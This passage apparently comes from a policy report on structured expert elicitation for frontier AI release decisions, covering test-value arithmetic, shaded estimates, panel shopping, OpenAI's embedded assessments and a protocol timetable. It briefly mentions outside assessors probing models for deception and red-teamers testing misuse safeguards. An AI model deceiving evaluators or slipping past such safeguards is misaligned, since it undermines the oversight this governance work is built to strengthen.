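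Suppose the company's alternative to a full release is to limit the model's hacking abilities to vetted customers for a year. This would lose $10 million of business and make the risk negligible. A full release has an expected cost of 1.87% of $1 billion, or $18.7 million, so without a test the company should restrict the model and lose the $10 million. (These figures match the tolerance, because 1% of $1 billion is also $10 million.)

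Now suppose the testers would get through 90% of the time if the safeguards are weak and 10% of the time if they are strong. The chance that the testers get through is 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 10%, or about 37%. If the testers fail, the chance that the safeguards are weak falls from 33% to about 5%, by Bayes' rule.

| Result of the test | Chance of this result | Annual risk given the result | Better choice | Expected cost |
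|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers get through | 37% | 4.1% | Restrict | $10m |
| Testers fail | 63% | 0.55% | Release in full | $5.5m |

The average expected cost with the test is $7.1 million, so the test is worth up to $2.9 million. A perfect test would be worth $4.7 million. A poor one, in which the testers get through 60% of the time against weak safeguards and 40% of the time against strong ones, would be worth nothing, because even if the testers failed to get through, the risk would be about 1.5% and the company would still restrict the model.

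Before the test, the facilitator should ask each reviewer what they would estimate after each possible result. If A would still answer 0.1% after the testers got through, the test won't settle the dispute. Before the company pays for the test, the facilitator needs to find out why that result wouldn't change A's estimate.

The calculation depends on whose losses the company counts. Most of the $1 billion would fall on other people. A company that counted only its own share would conclude that neither the restriction nor the test was worthwhile. A company that used the median would not consider the test, because its estimate would already be under the limit.

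### Shaded estimates and the cost of candour

A reviewer who knows the pooling rule and the tolerance can work out which answer will produce the result she wants. If B really believed 2%, the arithmetic mean would be 0.87%, and B could block the release by answering 5%. A geometric mean instead favors reviewers who want to release. Reviewer A could cut the result from 0.63% to 0.14% by answering 0.001%, which would barely affect the arithmetic mean.

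The facilitator can make this harder by asking only about the separate steps and calculating the total herself. She can also score answers once later events settle them, and keep each reviewer's record from one release to the next. But a determined reviewer can do the same calculation, and most estimates of catastrophic risk will never be scored. Including reviewers with no stake in the company helps more, though they may have reputations for caution or optimism to protect.

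Some reviewers will understate the risk out of fear. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the company's oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals and the communications about them have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that they themselves acted within the company's norms. They ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Whichever account is right, an employee who believes that an alarming estimate could get her fired has a reason to give a lower one.

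An outside facilitator could collect the estimates under codenames, keep the list of names and give managers only the anonymous results. This protects people less on a small panel, where colleagues can recognise one another's arguments. The company could also promise in writing not to penalise anyone for an estimate, but staff will judge that promise by how the company treats the first person whose estimate delays a profitable release.

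### Choosing the panel or the limit afterwards

A company that dislikes a panel's answer could convene another panel. If a borderline model has a 30% chance of passing with any one panel, it has a 66% chance of passing with at least one of three (1 − 0.7³). The company could also raise its risk tolerance to 2% after seeing the answer, or claim that expert B was never properly qualified.

A company can guard against quiet changes to its plan by filing a dated copy of the questions, panel, pooling rule and tolerance with a board committee or an outside body before the first estimate. The record should list every panel the company convenes, including any it abandons. The company may have good reasons to change the plan, such as a reviewer falling ill, but it should write them down before it sees the new result. Outsiders need to see the record as well, because filing it doesn't stop the company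 from choosing a lax tolerance or a friendly panel at the start.

### Too much precision and too little time

Reporting the pooled estimate as 1.87% makes it look like a measurement, when it summarises three opinions that differ by a factor of 50. The facilitator should round it to "about 2%", put the range next to it and say what would change the decision. The company could also agree in advance to do more testing before deciding if the result is within a factor of three of the tolerance, here from 0.33% to 3%. The mean, median and geometric mean in the example all fall in that zone, so the choice among those three would no longer matter. The performance-weighted mean falls just outside it, so a small difference in the estimate can still change what happens next when the result is near a limit. An executive under pressure may also treat "needs more testing" as "nearly approved".

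Speed is harder to fix, because IDEA's two rounds may take longer than a company has between finishing a model and releasing it. A standing panel could answer most questions in advance, giving separate estimates for different test results ("if the filter misses 2% of requests" and "if it misses 10%"). Once the test is done, the facilitator uses the matching estimate and reconvenes the panel only for steps that have changed. These estimates won't cover model behavior that nobody thought to ask about, so reviewers need a way to call for a new question, and someone with the authority to delay the release while they answer it.

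### The dispute terms in OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI has recently agreed on procedures for handling some disagreements with outsiders. On 16 November 2026, it announced a first group of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms under which Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation,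 the company's nonprofit parent. If that isn't enough, Transluce can approach the committee directly.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, the committee will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

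*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months and places great importance on a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the pilot's terms. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

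These terms make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding, but they do little to help staff speak candidly to assessors. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before they discuss anything substantial. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In September, Altman had promised access comparable to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable.

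*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to handle an assessor's serious concerns: no formal procedure, a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or a government body. Transluce's terms allow concerns to go to the board. This gives the terms some force because, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee can require the company to reduce a risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend going to a government body if the company's governance fails to resolve a particularly serious concern.

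They also want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt. OpenAI did something similar when METR reviewed its methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI recorded in the model's documentation which outside recommendations it had applied and why (METR, 2025).

The escalation steps that Transluce describes deal mainly with the conditions of its work. They don't set out how OpenAI should weigh Transluce's opinion against that of OpenAI's own experts when they disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Each assessor and OpenAI's staff could also give the committee probabilities for the same few precisely worded questions. The committee could then see how far apart their estimates were, and later events would show whose were closer on some of the questions.

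### Whether anyone requires structured elicitation

The leading companies' frameworks leave even ordinary outside testing largely to the companies' discretion. In the passages that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they use external evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI says it does so "when available and feasible".

The law is somewhat stricter about who looks at a model, but not about how experts reach a judgment:

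- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Touzet and colleagues note that it also calls for risk modelling.
- Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. It also requires a yearly independent audit of whether they comply with the law.
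- California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

The White House and several AI companies also released a joint commitment on frontier AI in the autumn of 2026, but it is voluntary (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

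None of these provisions requires a company to collect probabilities from experts, score the experts on seed questions or fix a pooling rule. A company could still adopt structured elicitation under any of them, and an auditor in Illinois could check whether it had followed its own procedure. Safety cases could also use structured elicitation. OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. That documentation could include the panel's estimate for each disputed claim.

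### A protocol and timetable

The timetable below assumes 8 to 12 reviewers, about half from outside the company, and a facilitator who doesn't report to anyone responsible for the launch.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks before the decision | Decision-maker | Defines the harm, the period and the tolerance. Lists requirements that no estimate can override. States what the company will do if the result is above, below or close to the limit. |
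| 7 weeks | Facilitator | Recruits the panel, records conflicts of interest, and fixes the pooling rule and the conditions for changing it. Lodges the whole plan with a board committee or outside body. |
| 6 weeks | Facilitator | Writes up to 20 target questions and tests the wording. Draws about 15 seed questions at random from a list covering several models and safeguards. |
| 4 weeks | Reviewers | Read the same evidence about the finished model. Answer the seed questions, then the target questions, alone. |
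| 3 weeks | Reviewers | Exchange reasons in writing under codenames, then give second estimates alone. |
| 2 weeks | Facilitator | Pools the estimates by the agreed rule and shows the other rules beside it. Reports every estimate, the reasons and the step that causes most of the disagreement. |
| Last 2 weeks | Company and reviewers | If the result is close to the limit, run the test most likely to change the decision. Reviewers update their estimates. |
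| Decision day | Decision-maker | Decides, and explains in writing any departure from the agreed rule. Answers the reasons of the most worried reviewer. |
| 90 days after release | Facilitator | Scores the questions that events have settled and adds the results to each reviewer's record. |

The plan should also list events that would cancel the estimates early, such as a change to the safeguards. A test that takes more than two weeks, like the three-week exercise in the example, delays the decision unless the company restricts access in the meantime.

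Everything before the four-week mark can happen while the company is still training the model, and a standing panel can reuse much of it for the next release. The remaining work on the finished model takes about four weeks, which would just fit a schedule like GPT-6 Astra's. A company with less time could weight the experts equally instead of by performance, or ask five questions instead of 20. It should keep the private first round and the written tolerance, which take very little time and are the hardest parts to reconstruct honestly afterwards.
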